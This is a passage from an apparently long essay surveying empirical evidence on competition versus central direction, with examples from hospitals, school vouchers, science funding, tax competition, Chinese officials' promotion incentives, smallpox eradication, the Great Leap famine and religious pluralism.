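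Competition might help emergency patients by improving hospital management. Closing a hospital loses votes, so governments shut fewer hospitals where elections are close. Hospitals near such areas have more rivals for reasons that have little to do with their quality. Bloom and colleagues found that these hospitals were better managed, and that better managed hospitals had fewer heart-attack deaths.

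Moscelli and colleagues later repeated the test with nine years of records on individual patients and three kinds of emergency. The table gives their estimates of how much the 2006 reform changed the death rate at a hospital with an average number of rivals.

| Emergency | Average death rate | Change, in percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 7.0% | −0.18 | −0.91 to +0.56 |
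| Hip fracture | 3.5% | −0.62 | −1.22 to −0.01 |
| Stroke | 16.6% | −0.16 | −1.12 to +0.79 |

Only the fall in deaths from hip fractures was statistically significant, and only barely. The benefit was larger for patients from poorer areas, although opponents had feared that choice would favour the rich.

The result for heart attacks shrank because Moscelli and colleagues adjusted for the type of heart attack, and for changes over time in how much patients' age and condition affected their risk. Death rates range from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on the type. If half of a hospital's patients have the mildest type and half have the most dangerous, 6.5% of them die. If the mildest type rises to 60% of recorded cases, the figure drops to 5.8%, even with no change in treatment. The critics were therefore right to worry about what hospitals recorded, though neither side has shown that recording explains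 all of the earlier result.

Gains in one service may also have come at the expense of another. The same department usually treats hip fractures and does planned hip replacements, and hospitals compete only for the planned operations. Yet other studies cited by Moscelli and colleagues found that competition did not improve planned hip replacements and may have made them worse. A writer for the Health Foundation, a British charity, thought that competition might have a marginal benefit at best, too small to justify a title like *Death by Market Power*. The later evidence on the 2006 reform roughly supports that view. The evidence that competition did harm in the 1990s comes from fewer studies, and nobody seems to have tested it with the more detailed records that Moscelli and colleagues used.

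### Rivals with one yardstick

The government rated all these hospitals every year on the same measures, which included clinical care but gave heavy weight to finances, and managers with poor ratings could lose their jobs. A hospital could not choose different goals, such as putting long conversations with dying patients above short waiting lists, and see whether the public agreed. The hospital studies therefore show what happens when competition pushes organisations towards a metric that someone else has chosen.

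Central direction is a serious alternative for that purpose. Between the two periods of competition, the government set targets that cut waiting times substantially, as Gaynor and colleagues acknowledge. It was less successful at reorganizing hospitals. From 1997 it merged many of them, and the typical patient's local market went from seven hospitals to five. Propper reports that the mergers brought no improvement in waiting times, clinical results or output per worker, and left the hospitals' finances worse. An authority with a clear goal can often reach it by measuring progress, but the mergers fit Kay's complaint that planners who make one large decision get little chance to find out that it was wrong.

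Different goals could matter in medicine because a hospital can be good in some ways and not in others. Propper cites research which found that 16 measures of hospital quality in England were only weakly related and sometimes moved in opposite directions. The top hospital for hip patients might be mediocre for heart patients. Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each measure gets, and a single official rating applies the same weights for everyone.

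### A national market in schools

Schools in a voucher system, where public money follows the pupil, have more room to differ. In 1981 Chile began paying private schools for each pupil they enrolled, on much the same terms as public schools. More than 1,000 private schools opened, some run by the Catholic Church and many for profit, and the share of pupils in private schools rose by about 20 percentage points.

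The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola (2006) compared about 150 Chilean municipalities. If competition improved schools, results should have risen faster where private schools grew most. They found no sign of this in average test scores, the share of pupils repeating a year or how long children stayed at school, but they found that the better pupils had left public schools for private ones.

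They looked at whole municipalities because comparing schools would have misled them. Suppose a town's public school has 100 pupils. Forty of them score 60 on a test and the rest score 40, so the average is 48. A private school opens and attracts 20 of the stronger pupils. Its average is 60, while the public school's drops to 45, so the private school looks 15 points better. The town's average is still 48, because nobody has learned anything more.

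The main doubt is that private schools did not open at random. They grew most in larger, richer and more urban places. If they also tended to open in towns where the public schools were getting worse, the comparison would understate their benefit. Hsieh and Urquiola tried to correct for this and still found no gain, although such corrections are never certain.

Chile's rules may have mattered as much as competition itself. For many years private schools could turn down pupils, and from the 1990s most of them could charge parents a fee on top of the voucher. A school could then succeed by choosing its pupils well, which is easier than teaching them better. In 2008 the government began paying about 50% more for each poor pupil, and a 2015 law began to phase out selection, fees and profit in schools that receive public money. The gap in test scores between poor and better-off pupils narrowed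 after 2008, but researchers disagree about how much of this was due to the extra money.

### What parents reward

In a New York study by Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues, finalized in 2020, parents chose schools based on their pupils and not on their effectiveness, meaning how much a school added to test scores, graduation and college attendance. If parents elsewhere choose the same way, schools might compete for the wrong thing. To separate effectiveness from the achievement pupils brought with them, the researchers also used applicants' lists of schools to correct for differences between pupils who listed ambitious schools and those who didn't.

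They also tested whether parents chose schools that were especially good for children like their own, even if those schools were average for everyone else. Such sorting would help plural competition. After allowing for classmates, they found no sign of it either. This finding covers only academic results, and a family may sensibly care about safety, friends or the journey home.

Parents may have been unable to tell which schools were effective. The researchers needed several years of records from the whole city to estimate effectiveness, while any visitor can see who attends a school. Because schools with strong pupils did improve results more on average, choosing them was a reasonable rule of thumb. If a city published good estimates of effectiveness, parents might choose differently, although schools would then have a reason to try to influence the estimates.

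A study of Trinidad and Tobago by Diether Beuermann, Kirabo Jackson and colleagues (2023) is more encouraging. They followed pupils whom the national system had placed in schools partly by chance. The schools that raised test scores most were often not the ones that did most to keep pupils out of trouble with the police, prevent teenage motherhood or help pupils into work. Parents preferred schools that did well on test scores or on these other outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for classmates and distance. Parents of weaker pupils gave more weight to the other outcomes, relative to test scores, than parents of stronger pupils did.

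This is some of the best field evidence that families want different things from schools and can act on those preferences. A single test-based metric would have missed much of what parents of weaker pupils were looking for. But the study compares schools as they were, so it does not show whether schools changed to attract these families.

### Schools with convictions of their own

American voucher programmes come closer to testing competition between schools with different goals, because many of the private schools are religious and teach their faith alongside ordinary subjects. In Louisiana, poor children at weak public schools could apply for a private place, and oversubscribed schools chose among applicants by lottery. Atila Abdulkadiroglu, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters (2018) compared lottery winners and losers one year after the programme went statewide. Attending a private school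 lowered maths scores by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 34th from the bottom.

Because selection was random, differences between families are unlikely to explain the damage. One possible reason is that the private schools that joined the programme had been losing pupils quickly, so they may have needed the money more than others did. Vouchers may therefore have kept open some schools that would otherwise have closed, much as a rich donor can. The schools may also have needed time to adjust to the state's tests, but the damage was probably too large for that to explain all of it.

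Ohio's EdChoice voucher programme looked worse on test scores than on later education. An early evaluation found that pupils who used the voucher did worse on state tests than similar pupils who stayed in public schools. But when Matthew Chingos, David Figlio and Krzysztof Karbownik (2025) followed the programme's early users into adulthood, 64% had enrolled in college, against 48% of the comparison group, and 23% had earned a bachelor's degree, against 15%. As with the Career Academies, a government that judged the schools by test scores alone would have missed a large difference in later outcomes. However, vouchers were not assigned by lottery. The researchers matched pupils on earlier test scores and background, but families who go to the trouble of using a voucher may also push harder for college.

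Vouchers may also affect the pupils who do not use them. Figlio, Cassandra Hart and Karbownik (2023) studied Florida's programme as it grew over more than a decade. Public schools improved more if they had many private schools nearby before the programme started. Their pupils scored higher on tests and were absent and suspended less, and poorer pupils gained the most. Hsieh and Urquiola looked for this pattern in Chile and did not find it. One difference is that Florida's scholarships went to poorer families for most of that period, so public schools were less likely to lose their richest pupils.

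Several states have since opened their voucher programmes to everyone, beginning with Arizona in 2022. Many of the first families to benefit already had children in private schools, so the money did not change their choice of school. Douglas Harris and Gabriel Olivier (2025) compared states and estimated that universal vouchers raised private school fees by about 5% to 10% and enrolment by only 3% to 4%. If schools respond to extra demand by raising prices, vouchers do little to help new kinds of school grow. It is too early to know how these programmes affect children's adult lives, and many of the states do not require private schools to give the state's tests.

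These studies do not show whether the religious schools achieved their own goals. Researchers compared the schools on test scores, college and absence, which are easy to count and matter to nearly everyone. A parent who wanted her son to keep his faith would need to know whether graduates still went to church at thirty, while a humanist parent might count their churchgoing as a failure. Because parents disagree, no common score for the schools is possible, but researchers could still check whether each kind of school does well by its own standard.

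### Two ways of paying for science

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared two research funders that used different metrics. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, mostly funds projects. A scientist proposes experiments, receives a grant for three to five years, and needs results to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds individual scientists and lets them change direction. Those in the study had five-year terms, which Hughes has since lengthened to seven. Their first review was lenient, and anyone who failed a review received temporary funding to wind down their work or find another funder.

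The length of support matters if good ideas take a long time to work. Suppose a scientist can choose between a safe project, with a 90% chance of producing something within three years, and a bold one, with a 20% chance of working in any given year. The bold project has a 49% chance of success within three years, 67% within five and 79% within seven. If there is a strict review after three years, a scientist who chooses the bold project has about an even chance of losing the laboratory. Even a scientist who thinks the bold project is worth ten times as much may choose the safe one.

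The researchers compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and worked mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled the Hughes group's. After their appointment, the Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1% in their field. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. The subjects of their papers moved further away from their earlier work, which suggests that they were exploring.

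This comparison has two weaknesses. The charity specializes in picking people, so it may have chosen scientists who were about to do their best work anyway, even if their past records did not show it. Its appointments also bring money and prestige along with patience, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. The rise in failures is harder to explain by good selection or prestige, since either should have made failures rarer. It fits the idea that tolerance for failure led scientists to take more risks.

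A country with only one of these funders would get a narrower range of science. But the study tests variety, not selection. An endowment funds the Hughes institute and Congress funds the NIH, so neither grows because its scientists do better. Both also want medical discoveries, so they differ more in their metrics than in their goals. A charity that cared only about rare diseases, or about patients in poor countries, would differ more from the NIH in its goals, and citations would be a poor measure of its success.

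The NIH copied a small funder without selection forcing it to. In 2004 it began giving Pioneer Awards, which support a person with bold ideas for five years. The small funder's example was enough to prompt the change, and the NIH did not have to lose scientists or money first.

The smaller funder's success may depend on the larger one, though. Many of the scientists Hughes appointed had built their reputations with NIH grants, and that record helped the charity choose them. If the NIH switched all its money to long, patient support, it would have to pick thousands of people with much less evidence, and some of them would spend years on ideas that a stricter funder would have stopped funding.

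## Evidence from competing governments

A family usually has to move to change governments, though it can change schools without moving. Competition between governments therefore works best if many people move because of policy.

### Why people move

If people choose where to live by what they want from government, as in Tiebout's model, cheaper moving should let them sort more finely and make towns less alike. *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2001) tests this prediction on American communities over more than a century in which moving became far cheaper.

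Over that time, the communities became more alike. Among the municipalities in the sample, variation in school taxes per head fell by two-thirds between 1880 and 1992. A county's education spending per head typically differed from the average by 66% in 1890 and by 25% in 1992. Counties' voting also became more similar. Most of the differences shrank fastest in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the costs of travel and communication seem to have fallen fastest.

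Rhode and Strumpf also used a national survey of over 50,000 homes. Only 5% of households that had moved in the previous year gave public services, including schools, as their main reason. About half named either work or family and friends.

Communities could have become more alike even if people were sorting, because state governments began to even out school spending and the children of immigrants grew more like their neighbours. So Rhode and Strumpf also compared 65 metropolitan areas at about the same date. Towns differed more from one another where commuting was expensive, again the opposite of what sorting by policy predicts. The two concluded that people sometimes move for policy, but that policy has not been their main reason for moving.

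Their data end around 1990, and American neighbourhoods have since become more divided by party. Jacob Brown, Enrico Cantoni and colleagues tracked this change from 2008 to 2020 using records on nearly all American voters. They attributed most of it to young people registering for the first time and older voters switching parties, and little to people moving.

Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, found more support for Tiebout by looking at much shorter moves. They divided urban California into 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and recorded which were near plants that had to report toxic emissions. They then compared the circles' population changes between 1990 and 2000. Some comparisons were only between circles in the same school district or postcode, to reduce the effect of differences in schools and jobs.

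Circles near a plant at the start lost 10% to 16% of their population relative to the others. Population rose by 5% to 7% where the plants left. These estimates count every circle equally, regardless of population. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted the circles by population, the loss near plants was 3% to 5%, and the gain where plants left was about 3%.

The two studies are compatible, because people may choose a city for its jobs and then avoid living near its chemical works. Even a few movers can matter to a council. If 10% of a town's households leave each year and 5% of those leave because of public services, the town loses one household in 200 for that reason each year, or about one in ten over 20 years.

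But nearly everybody wants clean air, so the Californian moves offer little evidence about whether people seek out neighbours with the same goals. In the comparison that weighted all circles equally, average household income rose by $2,000 to $3,000 less near the plants than elsewhere, which suggests that the people who moved away were richer. As in Penn's simulated city, people sorted partly by income.

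### Do governments race downward?

Sinn predicted that competition would push governments into cutting taxes, benefits and standards that their citizens would rather keep. If governments lower their tax rates at the same time, that does not prove him right, because they may all be responding to the same recession or fashionable idea.

Adam Isen (2014) avoided this problem in Ohio, where communities hold referendums on local taxes. He compared communities whose neighbours had narrowly approved a tax with those whose neighbours had narrowly rejected one. Chance largely decides very close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. He found no sign that communities changed their own taxes in response to their neighbours.

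National taxes on company profits look much more like a race. The average rate in rich countries fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to about 24% now. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008) studied 21 of these countries between 1982 and 1999 and estimated that when other countries cut their rates by 1 percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7. Suppose every government decides, for reasons of its own, that it would like a rate 1 point lower. Each then responds to the others' cuts, then to their responses, and the total fall is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. The researchers found this pattern only among countries that let capital move freely, which is good evidence that competition was the cause.

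Even so, these countries collect a larger share of national income from taxes on company profits than they did in the early 1980s. Governments removed many deductions when they cut the rates, more businesses became companies, and profits grew. Competition lowered the rates, and revenue might have been higher still without it.

Governments have reason to fear that generous benefits will attract people, but it is harder to show that they cut benefits because of that fear. Ole Agersnap, Amalie Jensen and Henrik Kleven (2020) studied Denmark, which in 2002 halved benefits for immigrants from outside the European Union. About 5,000 fewer came each year, and the number recovered when Denmark reversed the cut. In two-thirds of American states, cash benefits for poor families lost more than 40% of their value between 1970 and 1996. But the federal government was expanding food stamps at the time,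 and a family that lost a dollar of state benefits got about 30 cents more in food stamps. This gave every state a reason to cut benefits, whatever its neighbours did.

Environmental rules drive some firms away. Michael Greenstone (2002) estimated that American counties under strict federal air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to counties under looser ones. States therefore had a reason to go easy on polluters when President Reagan gave them more control over enforcement in the 1980s. Yet John List and Shelby Gerking (2000) found no general decline in environmental quality afterwards. National minimum standards were still in force, so states could compete only above that minimum.

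Governments treated people outside their borders worse. Hilary Sigman (2005) studied rivers in states that had taken over issuing pollution permits and found that water quality was about 4% lower downstream of those states. The race between governments was therefore weaker than Sinn feared in some areas, but spillovers did the damage that he and others expected.

### A floor under company taxes

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax the profits of large multinational companies at 15% or more, and many began to apply the rule in 2024. The agreement works without a world government because if one country taxes a company below 15%, another can collect the difference. Suppose a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. Its home country may then charge it another 10. The low rate no longer benefits the company, and the country offering it would do better to charge 15% and collect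 the extra 10 itself. Bermuda, which had no tax on company profits, introduced one at 15% for large multinationals in 2025.

Countries can still compete by other means. Suppose the same country charges 15 and gives the company back 10 as a tax credit that it can take in cash. The rules treat many such credits as extra income and not as a lower tax. They therefore count the company as paying 15 on an income of 110, or 13.6%, and the home country may add only about 1.5. After the credit, the company pays 6.5. (This leaves out an allowance for staff and buildings, which would lower the charge further.)

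The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies under the agreement, and in January 2026 the countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main cross-border charges. These groups still have to pay any minimum tax that a country imposes on profits earned there. Companies did not have to file their first returns until mid-2026, so most estimates of the revenue have been forecasts. The early evidence is that a common minimum tax can change what tax havens do, but that competing governments look for ways around it and a powerful member can negotiate its own terms.

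### Standards that rise

David Vogel, a political scientist, showed in *Trading Up* (1995) that competition can also raise standards. He called this the California effect. California has long limited car exhaust more strictly than the rest of the United States. Congress allowed this, later let other states adopt California's limits, and in 1990 brought the national limits close to them. German carmakers, who already met American limits, then supported stricter ones in Europe.

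The mechanism depends on the cost of making two versions of a product. Suppose a dirtier car is $100 cheaper to build, but a separate production line for it costs $50 million a year. A firm that sells 300,000 cars a year outside California would save only $30 million a year by building the dirtier car for those buyers, so it builds the clean one for everybody. It then has a reason to support a stricter national rule, which would force the same cost on its rivals.

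The California effect works for rules about products, in places with so many buyers that firms can't ignore them. Firms would stop selling in a small state rather than meet its stricter rules. The effect doesn't apply in the same way to rules about how factories operate, because a firm can make steel in a dirty mill and sell it anywhere. It also needs a central authority that lets one place be stricter than the rest. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump withdrew permission for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

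### Promotion as the prize in China

China's provincial and city governments have competed under a single authority, the Communist Party, which appoints their leaders. Many economists have argued that the Party promoted the leaders whose economies grew fastest, which would give thousands of ambitious officials a reason to pursue growth. This is closer to central direction than to competition between groups with different goals, because the rivals share one goal and one metric.

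The best-known evidence comes from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005). Among top Chinese provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995, those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

Later researchers have disagreed about this. *China's Local Political Turnover in the Twenty-First Century* (Luo and Qin, 2021) reports that another team reversed the result after correcting errors in how officials' careers had been coded. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao) examined provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 and found that growth did not improve their chances of promotion, while having worked with a central leader did. It adds that growth is a small part of officials' formal assessments, and that the assessment system took shape only in the later 1990s, too late to explain the earlier boom.

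Researchers disagree just as sharply about cities. Luo and Qin found that growth between 2000 and 2018 helped city leaders win promotion, especially party secretaries, who outrank mayors, and that fast growth in neighbouring cities hurt their chances. Wiebe, in *Essays in Chinese political economy*, found no link between growth and promotion for city leaders. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), he re-ran the main earlier studies of cities and reported that their results disappeared when he corrected data errors or made reasonable changes to the method. He mentions a 1994 tax reform, which left local governments short of money, as another possible reason for them to pursue growth.

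Promoting officials for economic growth is therefore not an established cause of China's success. Growth may improve the chances of promotion only for officials who already have connections to top leaders, which could explain why some samples show an effect and others don't.

Better evidence shows that officials work on whatever the party measures. Around 2003 the government tied promotion to the readings at river monitoring stations, which pick up pollution only from upstream. Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang (2020) compared polluting factories just above a station with those just below it. The factories above emitted less than half as much of the main pollutant, and their productivity was more than 24% lower, presumably because officials made only those factories clean up. There was no such gap before promotion depended on the readings.

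Officials can also manipulate the figures. *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China* (Zeng and Zhou, 2023) compares mayors on either side of the age limits for promotion. Before 2013, the prospect of promotion added 3.4 percentage points to a city's reported growth, more than many economists find believable. *The Limits of Meritocracy* finds a similar problem with the one-child policy. Mayors who reported better enforcement were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of enforcement that they could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The paper concludes that the government meant to reward merit but underestimated how hard merit would be to check.

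The party can change the contest when it goes wrong. In late 2013 it told those who assess officials not to rely simply on growth, and it began to set firm targets for air pollution. It also replaced many hand-operated monitors with automatic ones. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues (2022) found that reported levels of one pollutant rose by about 35% after the switch, which suggests how much local officials had been hiding. Air pollution has since fallen by roughly 40%. A central authority can act quickly once it sees its mistake, but by then Chinese cities had been polluted for decades.

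### Test sites that were bound to succeed

The Chinese government also tries out policies in a few places before deciding whether to apply them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identified 633 such trials since 1980 from nearly 20,000 official documents. About 46% of the trials did not lead to a national policy, so they did filter out some policies.

In theory, this solves a problem that competing governments have when left to themselves. In Callander and Harstad's model, each district waits for another to pay for an experiment. A Chinese official who takes part in a successful trial is 22% more likely to be promoted, so officials have a reason to go first.

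The same reward distorts the results. More than 80% of the trials took place in areas that were richer, on average, than those left out. Officials with good career prospects were keener to volunteer. Ministers also favoured places they knew, and when a former provincial official became a minister, the ministry sent about 29% more trials to that province. Once a trial began, the local government spent about 5% more on the policy area, but other places did not increase their spending when the policy became national.

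The central government did not fully allow for any of this. If a test county's income from land sales doubled for reasons unrelated to the trial, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on growth was 74% smaller after the policy spread beyond the test sites.

The places that differed most from the test sites gained least. One reform let provinces deal directly with counties on finances, bypassing the cities in between. It helped richer counties and harmed poorer ones, and Wang and Yang estimate that it would have had no net effect nationwide. The government began the trial in richer counties but did not extend the reform to the whole country. The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), reaches the same general conclusions about the choice of sites, the extra effort and how the government interpreted the results.

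Choosing sites by lottery would be easy and would remove much of this bias. The extra effort officials put into trials is harder to deal with, because the promise of promotion that leads them to run trials also leads them to make the trials look good. Wang and Yang do not estimate whether China would have done better or worse without trials, and a biased trial may still stop a disastrous policy.

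### Two Germanys

Comparisons of whole countries cover far more of life than any trial. Kay (2009), in *The Rationale of the Market Economy*, describes the division of Germany as a "controlled experiment", with central planning on one side and a market economy on the other. The two halves had shared a language, a legal system and a similar standard of living. After forty years, an East German worker produced perhaps a third to a half as much as a West German one.

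Kay attributes the gap mainly to planners trying too few new ideas and being slow to drop the bad ones. East Germany's best-known car, the Trabant 601, went on sale in 1964 and was still being made, with few changes, when the country collapsed. Buyers waited ten years or more for one, so the factory had nothing to gain by improving it. Kay notes that the planned economies did much better with military hardware, where the state was the customer and knew what it wanted.

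East and West Germany differed in more than their governments, though. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed that the two sides already differed in many ways before the war. The Soviet Union then stripped factories from its zone, while the West received American aid. About a fifth of the East's population left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not typical. These differences explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. North and South Korea diverged even further.

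The comparison is therefore strong evidence against running a whole economy from the centre. It is much weaker evidence about groups with different goals competing under common rules. West Germany had private firms, elections, strong trade unions, churches that ran hospitals, and states with their own school systems. East Germany lacked nearly all of these in any independent form, so nobody can tell how much of the West's success came from having several goals rather than from prices or from being able to vote a government out. Firms that all want profit might account for most of the gap by themselves.

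East and West Germany also did not compete under common rules. A right to leave disciplines a bad government only if the government cannot take that right away, and East Germany's government could. Until 1961, East Germans could take a train to West Berlin and stay there, and the country was losing workers by the hundred thousand every year. This was selection by members, and the East was losing. The government responded by building the Berlin Wall, which kept it in power for another 28 years.

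### Smallpox

Central direction has also achieved things that competition probably could not, such as the eradication of smallpox, which killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against the disease in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared it eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the world has since saved more than $1 billion a year on vaccination and treatment.

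Eradicating smallpox required every country to take part. If nine countries out of ten had eliminated the disease, travellers from the tenth could have brought it back, and all ten would have had to keep vaccinating. The United States had had no cases since 1949 but was still spending about $150 million a year on protection in the late 1960s. A country that acted alone would have received only a small part of the benefit, so each had a reason to leave the work to others, just as each school network would rather let another one test the new way of teaching bricklaying.

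Hardly anyone disagreed with the goal of eradicating smallpox. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed the campaign and gave huge quantities of vaccine, and the United States supplied much of the money and staff. Smallpox also suited eradication because it infected only humans, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination gave years of protection.

The centre set the goal but left much of the method open. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of each population against smallpox. If each patient infects five others, protecting four of those five leaves only one new case per patient, so vaccinating more than 80% makes the disease die out. In 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in Nigeria, had too little vaccine for that, so he found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, and the disease stopped spreading. The campaign copied his method in other countries.

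The smallpox campaign also worked hard to find out how many cases there were. In 1967 countries reported about 130,000, when the real number was probably over 10 million. Campaign staff wanted the reported figure to rise at first, because that meant they were finding more outbreaks, and later they paid rewards to people who reported a case. The same organisation had earlier run a global campaign against malaria, with an equally popular goal. That campaign relied heavily on one method, spraying houses with insecticide, and the organisation gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969, after mosquitoes had grown resistant and money had run short.

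### The famine of 1959–1961

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward to make China an industrial power within a few years. The party merged farms into huge communes, closed family kitchens and sent millions of farm workers to make steel. Most estimates put the death toll of the famine that followed between 15 and 45 million.

Local leaders competed to report record harvests. The 1958 harvest was about 200 million tonnes of grain, but the government announced 375 million. It based its demands for grain on such reports. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, and the state took about 40% of it for the cities and for export.

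Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that China still produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, and that more people died in the regions that produced more food per head, the reverse of the usual pattern. They argue that this happened because the state fixed its demands in advance and could not adjust them in time.

Suppose two villages each need 100 sacks of grain. Planners expect the first to harvest 200 and the second 120, so they demand the expected surplus, 100 sacks from the first and 20 from the second. Both harvests are 20% below the forecast, but the planners still collect the same amounts. The first village harvests 160 and keeps 60, and the second harvests 96 and keeps 76. Together they grew 256 sacks, enough to feed both, but people starve in both villages, and the more productive one suffers more.

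Officials' ambition made China's Great Leap famine worse. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. The alternates took more grain than the harvest justified, and more people died in their provinces. These local governments were also competing, and success meant loyalty to the plan.

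In an open society, people might have stopped it by complaining or leaving. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in the summer of 1959, but Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who agreed with him. Although honest reports about smallpox were rewarded, an honest report about grain could end a career, and officials went back to reporting good harvests. New household registration rules tied peasants to their villages, and in some places guards turned back those who tried to flee.

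The government cut its demands and imported grain in 1961. In Anhui, one of the worst-hit provinces, officials also let families farm their own plots, and output recovered quickly. Mao stopped this in 1962. In 1978, two years after his death, some villages in Anhui secretly tried it again, and this time provincial leaders protected them. Other provinces copied the idea, and by 1984 almost all of China's farming households farmed this way. The economist Justin Lin (1992) estimated that the change accounted for nearly half of the growth in crop output from 1978 to 1984.

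## Evidence from religions, cultures and political history

Chinese villages copied family farming because it grew more food, which all of them wanted. Religions, peoples and empires often disagree about what to value, so their history is closer to a test of competition between whole value systems. Their success also takes more varied forms, including converts, births and conquest.

### Churches that compete for members

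The sociologist Peter Berger argued in 1967 that competition would weaken religion. A belief seems obviously true when everybody shares it, but people whose neighbours belong to other churches have reason to wonder whether any church is right. Roger Finke and Rodney Stark, also sociologists, took the opposite view in 1988. They described competition as a "stimulus for religious growth" (quoted in Scheitle and Finke 2009, *Pluralism as Outcome*).

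Opfinger's *Two Sides of a Medal* (2013) summarises two reasons to expect religious participation to grow when churches compete, both from the economist Laurence Iannaccone. The clergy of a state church earn the same salary however many people come, so they have little reason to work hard. And no single church can suit everybody, since it cannot teach both that the messiah has come and that he is still to come. With several churches, more people can find one that fits their beliefs.

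Finke and Stark estimated that about 17% of Americans belonged to a church in 1776 and 34% in 1850. Over the same period, Methodists grew from under 3% of church members to about a third, while Congregationalists, whose churches several New England states had supported with taxes, fell from about 20% to 4%. Methodist preachers rode out to settlers whom no other church had reached, and they preached a different message. This was plural competition, and the churches that had relied on taxes lost. But many of the new members had lived too far from any church in 1776, so some of the growth came from gaining access to a church rather than from having a choice of churches.

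Most researchers looked for better evidence by comparing places. They measured pluralism as 1 minus the sum of the squares of the churches' shares of all church members, which is the chance that two church members picked at random belong to different churches. They then checked whether church membership was higher in places with more pluralism.

Voas, Olson and Crockett (2002) showed in *Religious pluralism and participation* that this method can produce a correlation even when there is no effect. In the table, each town has 100 people, and neither church affects the other.

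| Town | Catholics | Baptists | Church members | Pluralism index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.32 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.44 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| E | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.38 |

Across towns A, B and C, pluralism goes with higher membership, because the smaller church varies in size and the shares become more even when it grows. Across D, B and E, pluralism goes with lower membership, because the larger church varies and the shares become less even when it grows. Total membership rises in both cases, so whether the link is positive or negative depends only on which church varies more.

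Voas and colleagues cited a review that counted 193 tests of the question in 26 articles. They concluded that almost all the findings, on both sides, should be abandoned. Several well-known results were close to what chance would produce.

Following the same places over time does not necessarily solve the problem, because towns A, B and C could just as well be one town at three dates. *Religious Pluralism and Religious Adherence in U.S. Counties* compared counties in 1980 and 1990, allowing for lasting differences between them, and found a positive link between pluralism and adherence. The paper notes that changes in the mix of denominations over the decade complicate this result.

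Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Sacred Canopies or Religious Markets?*, used a safer method. They related religious diversity in every American county in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 to later changes in the county's religious membership. Greater diversity was followed by a fall in participation. The effect was large and held up under different measures of diversity and different controls. This supports Berger's prediction but not necessarily his explanation, since participation may also fall because people in a diverse county have fewer friends at their own church to bring them along.

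Opfinger compared countries using a religiosity score based on 14 survey questions. More diverse countries were less religious overall, but among the most developed countries, the more diverse ones were more religious. To avoid the flaw in the older studies, he counted people without a religion as a separate group. This can itself create a negative link between diversity and religiosity. If 30% of a wholly Catholic country stops believing, its diversity index rises from 0 to 0.42 while its religiosity falls, whatever caused the loss of faith. The county study is therefore the stronger evidence.

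Scheitle and Finke reply that the index measures how worshippers are spread across churches, not how much churches compete. That spread depends largely on who lives there. A town of Lutherans will have mostly Lutheran churches, so its low score doesn't mean that anyone lacks a choice. They expect diversity to raise participation only where people have fewer kinds of church than they would support, for example because the law protects one of them. This narrower claim is about ending a monopoly, and American counties in 1980 had no legal monopoly.

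Membership can also be a poor measure of a church's success by its own standards. A strict church may prefer 50 devout members to 500 who come only at Christmas.

### Norms that help a group to spread

Religious groups may also grow because their rules make members help one another. Anthropologists such as Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich have developed this idea into a theory of cultural group selection, in which groups with more useful norms spread at the expense of others. Suppose one village on a river expects everybody to help repair the dyke, and its neighbour leaves repairs to volunteers. Each person in the first village would be better off shirking if nobody noticed, but the village as a whole has drier fields than its neighbour.

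Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, list four ways a village's norm can spread. People who like the norm may move to the village, its families may have more children, its people may survive floods and wars that destroy other villages, or neighbours may see its harvests and copy the norm.

Competition between groups would rarely work for inherited traits, because marriage and migration soon blend the genes of neighbouring groups. Newcomers learn the local norms, as they did in Gürerk's punishing group, and risk punishment if they ignore them, so norms can stay different even when people move.

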